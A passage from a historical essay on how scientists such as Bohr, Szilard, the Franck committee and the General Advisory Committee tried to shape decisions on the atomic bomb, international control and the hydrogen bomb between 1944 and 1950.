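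### Cleared but shut out

Several people defended Bohr's character. At the White House on 22 September, Bush and Cherwell told Roosevelt that Bohr was an important physicist who had contributed to the work and supplied useful information about Germany. Bush described how carefully the Americans had made sure of his discretion. According to Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush and Groves agreed the next day that there was little danger of an indiscretion. Cherwell sent Churchill a written defence of Bohr, which Halifax and Campbell had helped to draft under Anderson's supervision.

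This protected Bohr from any personal consequences but did not advance his proposal. He had no further contact with Roosevelt, and he wanted to see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, but never did. According to Byers, when Albert Einstein heard about the failure, he suggested that he and Bohr write directly to leading scientists in the main countries. Bohr refused because he thought they should respect wartime security.

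Bohr wrote his second memorandum in March 1945, when the first meeting of the United Nations was approaching and he feared that the allies would leave the bomb out of their plans for the peace. He added that every large industrial and military plant would have to be open to international inspection, and that a standing committee of experts would keep the rules up to date. He thought inspection was feasible because making the material for a bomb required special kinds of plant. Roosevelt may never have read the memorandum. He died on 12 April, while Halifax and Frankfurter were discussing Bohr's hopes in a park beside the White House.

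By then Bohr's allies had begun to treat him as a liability. In June Roger Makins, a British diplomat in Washington, reported to London that Bohr had "shot his bolt" and suggested that officials prolong his coming visit to England. Anderson decided to keep him there until after the bomb had been dropped. When Bohr tried to return to America in July, officials said they were having difficulty arranging a flight. According to Hymans, Anderson had not changed his mind about diplomacy. He and Halifax still worried about using the bomb without it, but they no longer thought Bohr could help bring it about.

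Bohr's advice easily passes the first two tests of influence, because he met both Roosevelt and Churchill, and saw Roosevelt almost eleven months before the first bomb test. It fails the third because the leaders chose continued secrecy. His campaign may even have hardened their position by prompting them to put the refusal in writing, but the effect was probably small because the Quebec Agreement already gave Churchill a veto over telling anyone else.

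### Could the plan have worked?

Stalin already knew about the bomb project. According to a review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, Soviet intelligence had obtained a copy of the British MAUD report, almost certainly from the spy John Cairncross. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, later supplied much more. Telling Stalin that the project existed would have given away little. It could only have changed what he thought his allies intended, and perhaps what he was willing to discuss.

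In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb*, Farmelo credits Bohr with seeing first and most clearly that building the bomb without informing the Soviets would almost certainly lead to an expensive and dangerous arms race. Holloway's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* offers some support for the idea that the secrecy did damage. It says that Stalin and his colleagues saw the bombing as directed against the Soviet Union. Stalin would at least have had less reason to see it that way if the allies had consulted him a year earlier. Hymans argues that an early British push might have led to serious planning for control, because American thinking was still unformed in the spring and summer of 1944 and Britain had considerable leverage. DeGroot doubts that any British leader could have done much to restrain American atomic policy.

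Even if Roosevelt and Churchill had been willing, they would have needed Stalin to accept foreign inspectors in his factories. Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr more than almost anyone, wrote that nothing he knew of Stalin's behaviour gave "any shred of hope on that score".

Bohr also seems not to have considered the risk that a solemn approach from Roosevelt in 1944 might have taught Stalin the bomb's importance a year early. Stalin could then have talked about control while speeding up his own programme. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising Holloway's findings, reports that Stalin and his closest colleagues did not understand how much the bomb would matter in international relations, even though Fuchs had told them about the planned test and the intention to use the weapon on Japan. It was only after the bombings that Stalin gave Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project,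 whatever resources he asked for.

Truman's exchange with Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945 is weak evidence for either side. Truman mentioned that the United States had a powerful new weapon, and Stalin showed little interest. But Bohr's plan depended on approaching the Soviet Union before the bomb had worked and inviting it to talks. Truman spoke after the bomb had worked, did not say that it was atomic, and did not propose any talks.

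Bohr's plan probably would not have prevented a Soviet bomb. It might have made the first years of the arms race less hostile, or given governments a head start on the technical problems of inspection. Oppenheimer thought that acting on Bohr's advice would at least have cured Americans of their delusions about how much secrecy could achieve. Bohr had hoped for more than this. But because spies had already given the Soviets the secret, trying the plan would have done less harm than Churchill thought, apart from the danger of hurrying Stalin along.

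### Influence on other advisers

Bohr had more effect on Oppenheimer than on either leader. Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr made the work at Los Alamos seem hopeful to people who had misgivings about it. In June 1945 Oppenheimer and three other physicists, as scientific advisers to Stimson's committee on atomic policy, recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it and inviting suggestions for cooperation. The recommendation, quoted in The Diplomat's *What if the United States Had Told the Soviet Union About the Bomb* (2016), is close to what Bohr had been asking for. He was not its only possible source, because the Chicago scientists who wrote the Franck Report that month had come to similar conclusions. The committee accepted the idea, but in the end Truman only made a casual remark to Stalin about a new weapon at Potsdam.

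Bohr's influence on Bush and Conant is much harder to show. They had sent Stimson a memorandum about the bomb's postwar future a few days before the White House meeting of 22 September, and Bush's garbled summary of Bohr's ideas shows that Bush's own had not come from Bohr. Bush already feared that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia, and he hoped that Soviet scientists would join open scientific discussion after the war.

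Bohr's campaign did affect Roosevelt's advisers, but by accident. Roosevelt called the meeting because he was worried about Bohr, and there Bush learned how far the president had gone in discussing postwar atomic policy with Churchill without consulting his advisers. Bush and Conant were disturbed, and Bush resolved to speak to Stimson soon. After Roosevelt's death, Bush also gave Bohr's memoranda to Stimson, who appointed the committee shortly afterwards. Bohr probably strengthened a view these men already held and helped make it seem urgent.

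After the war Bohr kept pressing for what he called an open world, in which every country would have access to information about conditions, technology and military preparations in every other. In 1944 he had seen openness as a requirement for controlling the bomb. By 1948, with United Nations talks on control making no progress, he thought openness had to come first. He wanted the United States to offer full openness on a mutual basis. He now answered the objection that the Soviets would refuse by arguing that the offer would improve America's moral position whatever the response, and that a government that rejected it would be admitting that it lacked confidence in its own cause. He put this to George Marshall, the Secretary of State, who listened carefully but did not make the offer when he spoke at the United Nations.

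Bohr had avoided public debate while he thought the negotiations might succeed. On 9 June 1950 he published his case in the open letter to the United Nations, with extracts from the memoranda he had written for Roosevelt and Marshall. By then the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb, the year before, and the United States had decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb. The Korean War began just over two weeks after the letter.

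## What could the Chicago scientists change before and after Hiroshima?

By the spring of 1945 many scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) in Chicago had finished their main work on the bomb. They had built the first reactor, designed the larger ones that made plutonium and found a way to extract it. Between March and July some of them tried and failed to prevent a surprise atomic attack on Japan. After the war many of the same people fought the government's first bill on atomic energy, and Congress eventually passed a different one.

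The Chicago scientists had begun to discuss the bomb's consequences in 1944. That November, a committee that included Enrico Fermi and James Franck and was led by the metallurgist Zay Jeffries finished a survey of the future of atomic research. According to the online magazine Inkstick, the committee believed scientists had a "moral responsibility" to inform the public and to work for international supervision of atomic energy. But the Jeffries Report dealt mainly with the postwar years and did not settle what the government should do with the first bombs.

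### The order of events

In March 1945, with Germany close to defeat, Szilard thought the original reason for building the bomb no longer applied. He wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt warning that its use could start an arms race with the Soviet Union. Einstein gave him another letter of introduction. Roosevelt died on 12 April, before Szilard could see him, and Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, a former senator who was about to become Secretary of State.

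Szilard met Byrnes on 28 May at Byrnes's home in South Carolina. Byrnes flatly turned him down, according to the Nuclear Museum in Albuquerque. Szilard later recalled Byrnes saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars, and that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage in Eastern Europe.

Byrnes was also Truman's representative on the Interim Committee, which Stimson had appointed to advise him on atomic policy. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. It chose as the target "a war plant surrounded by workers' homes", according to minutes quoted in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb* (Kirstein, 2001). The Chicago scientists' other documents on the bombing all came after this recommendation.

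| 1945 | Scientists | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| March–April | Szilard writes a memorandum for Roosevelt | Roosevelt dies (12 April) |
| 28 May | Szilard meets Byrnes | |
| 1 June | | Interim Committee recommends use without warning |
| 11 June | Franck's committee finishes its report | |
| 16 June | Scientific Panel sees no alternative to military use | |
| 21 June | | Interim Committee agrees with the panel |
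| 4 July | | Britain formally consents to the bombing |
| Mid-July | Farrington Daniels polls the Met Lab | |
| 17 July | Szilard completes his petition | |
| 25 July | Petition leaves for Groves's office | Army orders the bombing |
| 1 August | | Groves passes the petition to Stimson's office |
| 6 August | | Hiroshima |

It is hard to say on which of these dates the decision to use the bomb was made. The Interim Committee could only advise. In Johnson's *Oral History Interview with R. Gordon Arneson* (1989), Arneson, the committee's secretary, recalled that Stimson did not ask for its opinion on using the bomb, because he thought that was a matter for himself and General George Marshall to take to the president. Arneson's minutes from the time show that the committee gave its opinion anyway, and they are better evidence than a memory more than forty years old. Roosevelt and Churchill had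 already written at Hyde Park that they might use the bomb on Japan, and by June 1945 most officials were discussing how to use it rather than whether to.

Officials behaved more as if they had settled the matter by 1 June than as if it remained open until the order of 25 July. Franck's committee reported six weeks before the order, but ten days after 1 June. The petition came nearly seven weeks after 1 June.

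Lateness cannot be the whole explanation, though. Szilard reached Byrnes, one of the people closest to Truman, four days before the Interim Committee made its recommendation. People with much better standing than Szilard also failed. Hymans found that Lord Halifax, the British ambassador, went to Stimson on his own initiative to suggest giving the Japanese 48 hours' warning. Ralph Bard, undersecretary of the navy and a member of the committee, proposed on 27 June that the United States warn Japan and offer to let it keep its emperor. According to Kirstein, Bard's plan would have delayed the bombing by only two or three days.

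### The Franck Report

On 2 June, Arthur Compton, who directed the Met Lab, told his staff about the Interim Committee, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*. He let Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, lead a study of the bomb's social and political effects. In *Not just Oppenheimer*, von Hippel (2024) partly credits Bohr for Franck's sense of responsibility. Franck's seven-man committee also included Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium. The chemist Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the committee's report and later said Franck and Szilard were responsible for its emphasis on Japan.

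Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) began *The Franck Report* with the arms race. They thought secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts by 1940. Buying up the world's uranium would not work, since a country as large as the Soviet Union probably had its own. A larger stock of bombs would not make Americans safe, because an enemy with fewer bombs might be more tempted to strike first. The United States was especially exposed because so much of its population and industry was in a few cities. Without an international agreement, they saw no protection except breaking up those cities and scattering the factories.

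The Chicago scientists believed that every country would want an agreement to ban the bomb and that only mistrust stood in the way. They thought other governments would find it hard to trust an American proposal for a ban if the United States had secretly built the bomb and suddenly dropped it on a city. They therefore suggested first demonstrating it to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan still fought on, the United States could use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and the American public, perhaps after an ultimatum.

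They also argued that if an agreement was impossible, an early attack was an even worse idea, because it would start the arms race and prove to everyone that the bomb worked. The United States should put off even a demonstration, they said, and use the time to extend its lead. In their view, a surprise attack on Japan was therefore a mistake whether or not one was hopeful about international control. They acknowledged that during the wait the secret might leak and Congress might lose interest in paying for the work.

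The Chicago scientists made some good forecasts. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima. Their case was weaker on the war itself. They thought the first bombs would probably be too small to break Japan's will, and said that the American lives saved by a sudden attack might matter less than the loss of trust. They did not estimate how many people might die if the war went on longer. Stimson had to answer for those deaths, and the omission was the first objection to the scientists' case that he received.

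Compton sent the report to Stimson's office on 12 June with a covering letter, in which he wrote that if the bomb were not used, the war would last longer and more people would die. He also thought that without a "military demonstration" it might be impossible to convince the world that lasting security required sacrifices. Kirstein complains that Compton presented the report as a plea to outlaw the bomb and left out the conditions under which its signatories would have accepted an attack. George Harrison, who ran the Interim Committee in Stimson's absence, repeated the mistake when he told Stimson about the report two weeks later.

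Franck went to Washington to deliver the report and was told that Stimson was away. The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) leaves open whether Stimson ever read the report. In a recollection the museum also preserves, Rabinowitch described the experience as writing to people behind a "soundproof wall".

### The Scientific Panel's answer

Stimson's office asked the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel (Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer) about a demonstration of the bomb. The panel reported in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (16 June 1945) that their colleagues disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others stressed the chance to save American lives and thought that using the bomb might improve the prospects for peace. The panel leaned towards the second group. It could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw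 "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

The panel answered a different question from the one Franck's committee had raised. As von Hippel points out, the Interim Committee asked whether a demonstration would be as likely as an attack on cities to make Japan surrender. Franck's committee was concerned with what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack. The panel separately recommended telling the Soviet Union and other allies about the bomb beforehand, as Bohr had wanted, but it did not discuss whether a surprise attack would spoil the chance of controlling the weapon later.

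The panel had a reasonable case on the narrower question. Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) considered what a demonstration for the Japanese might have looked like in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*. A night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have been brightest about a second and a half after detonation and faded to a tenth of that brightness within eight seconds. Few officials would have seen it, and it would have left no lasting evidence. An explosion over forest near Tokyo would have flattened and burned trees across an area about three kilometres wide. Von Hippel and Yoshida think this might have impressed the government at least as much as the destruction of two distant cities, but they doubt that restraint would have stopped Stalin from building a bomb.

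The panel may also have been less united than its report suggests. In a letter to Lawrence on 9 August, the physicist Karl Darrow recalled Lawrence telling him that he had favoured a demonstration and had argued about it with the others for about an hour. Lawrence replied a week later that the discussion had lasted perhaps ten minutes. By then Japan had surrendered, which gave him a reason to play down his doubts.

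The four men disclaimed any "special competence" in political, social and military problems in their closing paragraph (Teaching American History, *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*). Yet predicting how Japan's leaders would react to a demonstration was such a problem, and the panel had no access to the intercepted Japanese messages that might have helped. Its answer was still useful to officials, who could now say that the project's senior scientists had considered a demonstration and rejected it. The Interim Committee repeated its recommendation on 21 June.

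### What did the Chicago poll show?

In July Compton asked Daniels, a chemist who helped run the Met Lab, to find out what its scientists thought. Daniels had section chiefs show their staff five options and collected the answers in envelopes. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists*, the question referred only to "any new weapons that may develop" in the war with Japan. Daniels left out two divisions. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the other divisions.

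| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Demonstrate the weapon publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
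| 5. Keep the weapon secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels dated the poll to Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books places the poll before the first bomb test on 16 July, so Thursday 12 July is more likely.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from these figures. The article *Unexpected Opposition* says they were manipulated to suggest that 87 per cent favoured some military use. Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, says that over 80 per cent favoured a demonstration. Both sums are correct. The 87 per cent combines options 1 to 3, which all allow full use in the end, and Mitchell's figure combines options 2 to 4, which all include a demonstration. Both totals include the 108 people who chose option 2 or 3. They wanted the United States to show Japan the weapon, give it a chance to surrender, and use the weapon fully only if it refused.

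The most popular option, a "military demonstration", is also the hardest to interpret. Kirstein notes that the phrase could mean a limited attack on a military target, but that people often used it as a euphemism for bombing a city. Compton used it in his letter about the Franck Report when he was arguing for an attack. On 24 July he told Colonel Kenneth Nichols, one of Groves's deputies, that option 2 was the most popular choice and his own preference. He had signed the panel's recommendation five weeks earlier and apparently saw no conflict between the two.

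If the voters understood the phrase as Compton did, 61 per cent of them accepted an attack on Japan as the first step. If they were thinking of an empty field or a naval base, only the 15 per cent who chose option 1 clearly endorsed what happened at Hiroshima. Even on Compton's reading, Japan got very little of the new chance to surrender that option 2 promised, because the attack on Nagasaki came three days later. The poll does show that most of these scientists opposed immediate full use of the bomb, and that very few opposed any use of it.

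### The petition that stayed in a file

Szilard wanted scientists to sign a moral objection. In *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), he asked Truman on 3 July to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war", and 59 people at the Met Lab signed. He sent copies to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with a letter, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (Szilard, 1945), reminding them that people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes. Oppenheimer stopped the petition from circulating at Los Alamos. At Oak Ridge, 18 scientists signed a version asking the government to warn Japan about the new weapon, while others signed a counter-petition that accused Szilard of endangering security.

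Szilard then softened the text to get more support. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 others asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Kirstein argues that both versions were conditional and that historians have exaggerated how much these scientists disagreed with official policy. The argument is convincing for the final version but less so for the first, where the request itself contained no exception apart from the reference to the present phase of the war.

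On 19 July Szilard gave Compton the signed copy of the petition in a separate envelope and asked that only people authorised to open the president's mail see the names. Compton passed the papers to Nichols, who sent them to Groves by military courier with a letter dated 25 July. On the same day the army issued an order, drafted by Groves, for its air forces to drop the first bomb as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed. Groves kept the petition until 1 August and then sent it to Stimson's office, where, according to the Nuclear Museum, an assistant marked it secret and filed it.

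There is good evidence that Truman never saw the petition. Arneson said so in 1946. According to notes he almost certainly wrote for the War Department, officials decided that "no useful purpose would be served" by sending it to the White House while the president was abroad. Compton and Daniels later claimed that the papers had gone to the White House, but Arneson had worked in the office that held them. Even if someone had forwarded the petition on 1 August, it would have reached Truman a week after the order.

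The Manhattan Project later compiled lists of the petitioners, rating each one "important" or "not important" and recording when many of them had left. Gene Dannen, who runs a website of documents about the decision to use the bomb, thinks officials used the lists to retaliate. Kirstein sees the lists as a sign of continuing surveillance but found no evidence of a purge.

### Civilian control of atomic energy

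After Hiroshima the scientists no longer had to go through Compton and Groves, because they could talk about the bomb in public. They began by opposing a bill drafted by the War Department and introduced in October 1945 by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. It would have created a part-time commission on which military officers could serve, and imposed severe penalties for breaches of secrecy. According to von Hippel, younger scientists feared that even university research would come under military secrecy. But Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a letter asking Congress to pass the bill quickly.

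May's committee tried to end its hearings after one day, but scientists protested and May had to allow a second, at which Szilard testified. Groups from Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and elsewhere sent representatives to Washington, who set up an office and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists within a month. Members of Congress and reporters were eager to meet them. By the end of the year the bill had stalled, and Senator Brien McMahon had introduced another that would put atomic energy under civilian control.

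The scientists also helped defend McMahon's bill. In March 1946, after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed giving a military board wide powers to review the new commission's work. The federation and its allies encouraged people to write to Congress, and Vandenberg accepted a narrower role for the board. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, created an Atomic Energy Commission with five full-time civilian members.

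von Hippel counts this as a success for the scientists, and on timing they deserve much of the credit. The War Department, the House committee and the most famous atomic physicists all wanted the May-Johnson bill to pass quickly. Without the protests it might well have got through the House before its opponents had organised.

The scientists probably had less to do with what replaced the May-Johnson bill. Truman's budget officials disliked the bill because it made the commission too independent of the president. McMahon, in his first year as a senator, had introduced an atomic energy bill in September, before the federation existed, and the Senate gave him a special committee to lead. Many members of Congress also favoured civilian control on principle. The scientists supplied expertise and public support to politicians who had their own reasons for wanting the change.

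The scientists largely got the civilian control they wanted, which the White House and leading senators also supported, but Congress did not share their views on secrecy. They had objected to the May-Johnson bill largely because of its secrecy, and the 1946 Act was also very strict. It defined a broad class of "restricted data" about bombs and their materials, which was secret unless the commission released it, and allowed the death penalty for passing it on with intent to harm the United States. The Canadian spy case had given Congress its own reasons to want these rules. The Act also created a joint committee of both houses to oversee the commission, which gave the committee's members lasting power over atomic policy.

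### From Oppenheimer's plan to Baruch's

Most of these scientists cared more about international control than about who ran the American laboratories. Some at Oak Ridge wanted a world government. According to Inkstick, four of them wrote to 154 leading figures, mostly American and British, for advice on creating one and received more than 100 replies. The campaign had no visible effect on policy, but Oppenheimer had a chance to work from inside the government.

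In January 1946 Byrnes, now Secretary of State, asked his deputy Dean Acheson to lead a committee on controlling atomic energy. Acheson's committee appointed five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority in Tennessee. Oppenheimer, the only nuclear physicist among them, taught the others the science and supplied most of the central idea.

The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail. If every country could legally run uranium mines and plants that made bomb material, inspectors would have to prove that the owners were secretly diverting some of it. The consultants proposed that an international authority own the mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Finding a national plant of that kind would then be enough to prove a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that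 seized those on its territory would gain no decisive lead and the others would have time to respond. Countries could still run safer reactors on "denatured" fuel, which the authority would make hard to turn into bombs.

Franck and colleagues had also suggested controlling uranium from the mine onwards and denaturing the material. The government set these proposals aside in June 1945, but they were close to its official policy by March 1946, when the State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. This similarity does not prove that Oppenheimer took the ideas from Franck's group, since they were common among project scientists.

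By then Truman had chosen Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators, and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the controls were working. Baruch presented the plan in June, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban and destroy all atomic weapons first and deal with enforcement later. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan got no further.

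Oppenheimer's influence on the American proposal is easier to show than any scientist's influence on the bombing. Officials had no comparable plan before the consultants met, and Baruch kept the international authority in the version he presented. Many scientists blamed the failure on Baruch, whose changes made it easier for the Soviets to refuse, but the original plan would probably have failed too. It required Stalin to let an international body run mines and plants on Soviet territory while the United States still had the only atomic bombs, and he had already ordered an all-out effort to build his own.

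The federation's influence soon faded as public interest fell and most of its members went back to research and teaching. According to von Hippel, after Klaus Fuchs confessed in 1950 to spying for the Soviet Union, the FBI closely watched scientists who favoured arms control agreements, and the federation declined until its revival in 1970.

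## Why did the official advisers fail to stop the hydrogen bomb?

The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had the standing that Bohr and Szilard lacked, because they sat on the General Advisory Committee, which Congress had created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act gave the committee nine members to advise the Atomic Energy Commission on scientific and technical matters (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*, 1952). The members held clearances for weapons work but had other jobs, and they met about every two months. Oppenheimer was the chairman, and the other members included Enrico Fermi, the Columbia physicist Isidor Rabi, Harvard president James Conant and Caltech president Lee DuBridge.

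The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission and, above them, the president held formal authority. But McGeorge Bundy, formerly Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the advice of the commission's General Advisory Committee had almost always settled technical questions. In October 1949 all eight committee members present advised against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later Truman decided to go ahead.

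### What the committee advised

A hydrogen bomb, which physicists called the Super, would fuse light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. Its main fuel would be deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Oppenheimer and Fermi had recommended research on it in 1945 as members of Stimson's Scientific Panel, and the advisory committee had supported a slow programme since early 1947. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that Los Alamos did practically no work on the Super between 1947 and 1949.

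The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, led to a push for the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for an effort comparable to the one that produced the atomic bomb. Ernest Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez went to Washington to argue for the Super and warned that the Soviets might already be ahead. Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on the weapon during the war, made the same case at Los Alamos. Strauss asked the commission to refer the question to its advisers, who met from 28 to 30 October.

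The advisers did not oppose all nuclear weapons. The General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended studying how to produce more bomb material and stepping up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. It also supported the "booster", an atomic bomb that used a little fusion to increase its power.

The committee explained that an atomic bomb would have to ignite the Super's deuterium, almost certainly with the help of tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen that ignites more easily but is hard to make. Nobody knew whether this would work, and only a full test could settle it. Even so, the members thought that "an imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once ignition was solved, the bomb could be as large as its carrier allowed, because deuterium was cheap and the designers could keep adding more.

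DuBridge explained in a letter that December that the area a bomb destroys rises as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousand times the energy destroys only a hundred times the area. For any realistic target, he thought, thirty atomic bombs could do the same job as one Super. Each Super would need enough fissionable material for four atomic bombs, and its tritium would take up reactor time that could have supplied four more, so it would replace thirty atomic bombs using the resources for eight. After allowing for other costs, DuBridge estimated that a Super would be only two or three times cheaper per unit of area destroyed.

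All eight members hoped that nobody would develop the Super, but they disagreed about whether an American promise not to build it should depend on the Soviet Union. Conant, Oppenheimer, DuBridge and three others wanted an unconditional commitment. They wrote that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. They said that if the Soviets built one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also thought the United States could set an example by holding back, and so put some limit on the "totality of war".

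Fermi and Rabi condemned the weapon even more strongly, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more conditional. They wanted Truman to say publicly that starting to develop the Super was wrong, and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build one. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because existing instruments would very probably detect a test.

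Galison and Bernstein find gaps in both arguments. Fermi and Rabi's condition implied that the United States would need a Super if the Soviets had one, but they wrote that atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. None of the eight advisers explained why they had supported slow research for more than two years and now opposed development.

The members had also changed their minds quickly. On 21 October Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". On the Saturday of the meeting, Fermi still thought the country had to explore it. Conant, who objected on moral grounds, seems to have done the most to persuade the others. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, believed that the committee might well have supported the Super without Conant.

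### Truman's decision

The commissioners split three to two against the Super, with Lilienthal in the majority. Lilienthal (1949) sent Truman their views in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* and noted that he had not given copies to the Secretary of State or the Secretary of Defense.

After the October meeting, the Super's supporters were much more active than its opponents. Senator Brien McMahon, who now chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent Truman a 5,000-word rebuttal. He asked what moral difference there was between one Super that burned a thousand square miles and 143 atomic bombs that did the same. On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to. In January they wrote a longer reply to the advisers, which Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson sent straight to Truman.

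The advisers, by contrast, went home after their meeting, and Rabi later regretted that they had left. They also obeyed Truman's order not to discuss the subject publicly. Oppenheimer did talk privately to Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State. Acheson afterwards asked how anyone could "persuade a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. The conversation apparently convinced Oppenheimer that he would lose, and he gave up a plan to appeal directly to the president.

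In November Truman had appointed Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal to advise him. His naval aide had suggested that they consult a staff that included Oppenheimer, Conant and George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning. Instead, officials from the three agencies did the staff work, and Bundy suspects that someone wanted a process easier to control. Compartmentalisation also limited what the sceptics could say. Kennan had doubts about the Super but did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had, so he could not judge whether the existing stockpile was enough.

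Johnson and Lilienthal disagreed so strongly that they and Acheson met only twice as a group. By 19 January Truman had already told Acheson that the Joint Chiefs' paper made good sense. On 31 January the three men recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, though Lilienthal joined reluctantly. They took the recommendation to Truman at the White House that day, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and said, "we have no choice". In March Truman secretly ordered preparations for production as well, partly because of the news that Klaus Fuchs had spied for the Soviet Union.

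The advisers reported three months before Truman's decision, so their advice did not fail because it came too late. Truman may never have read their report, though he had the commissioners' divided views and two long rebuttals of the advisers. Nobody seems to have asked Fermi or Rabi to develop their proposal.

Secrecy probably mattered less than the opponents later claimed. In a poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73 per cent supported the decision and 18 per cent opposed it. But about half also said they would have preferred to try for an agreement with the Soviets first, and by March more than two-thirds said so. A public debate would probably not have produced a majority for the unconditional promise that Oppenheimer and Conant wanted, but it might have given Fermi and Rabi's proposal a hearing.

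Oppenheimer and Conant also had a weak answer to the question that mattered most to Truman, which was whether the Soviet Union would hold back if the United States did. Bundy notes that neither ever gave solid reasons for thinking it would. They had a better argument that atomic bombs were enough to deter or answer a Soviet Super, but Truman would have had to accept that the Soviet Union might have a much larger bomb than the United States, only months after the first Soviet atomic test had shocked Washington.

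### When experts disagree

The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* summarises a 1962 book of the same name, in which the political scientist Robert Gilpin divided the scientists into three schools. The control school put its hopes in international agreement, the approach of the Franck Report and the American plan of 1946. The "finite containment" school, which included most of the advisory committee, accepted that the United States needed nuclear weapons to contain the Soviet Union but was reluctant to keep building more powerful ones. The "infinite containment" school, which included Teller and Lawrence, thought that control was possible only in a completely open world and that the arms race was unavoidable until the two countries settled their political differences.

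The scientists disagreed mainly about how the Soviets would behave and what American security required, political questions on which physicists had no special authority. The advisers themselves thought the Super would probably work, so better physics would not have ended the argument. Truman could find eminent scientists on both sides, which made it easier for him to follow the Joint Chiefs and Acheson.

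Gilpin recommended making scientists with opposed political views argue with each other, ideally in study projects that lasted months and included people from inside and outside government. Neither the advisers' weekend meeting nor Truman's three-man committee came close to this. The two physicists who addressed the advisers, Hans Bethe and Robert Serber, did not argue for the Super. Alvarez, who was not invited, waited at the entrance to the building and learned at lunch that Oppenheimer opposed it. Later, on Truman's committee, Acheson consulted Johnson and Lilienthal separately because he thought more joint meetings would be useless.

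Gilpin's schools fit the arguments better than the people. Galison and Bernstein show that most of the leading scientists changed sides at least once. Teller was the most consistent. In September 1945 Lawrence was on a panel whose members said they would prefer defeat in war to a victory won with the hydrogen bomb, but four years later he was campaigning for it.

These reversals gave the advisers' opponents an easy reply. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* of 25 November, Strauss quoted Oppenheimer and Fermi's panel, which in 1945 had called fusion one of the most important subjects for study.

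### The attempt to postpone the first test

For a year after Truman's decision, the Super looked even less promising than the advisers had thought. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that it was still impossible to say whether any such weapon was feasible. Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that the reaction in deuterium would die out. The commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean, told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean making 100 to 150 fewer atomic bombs.

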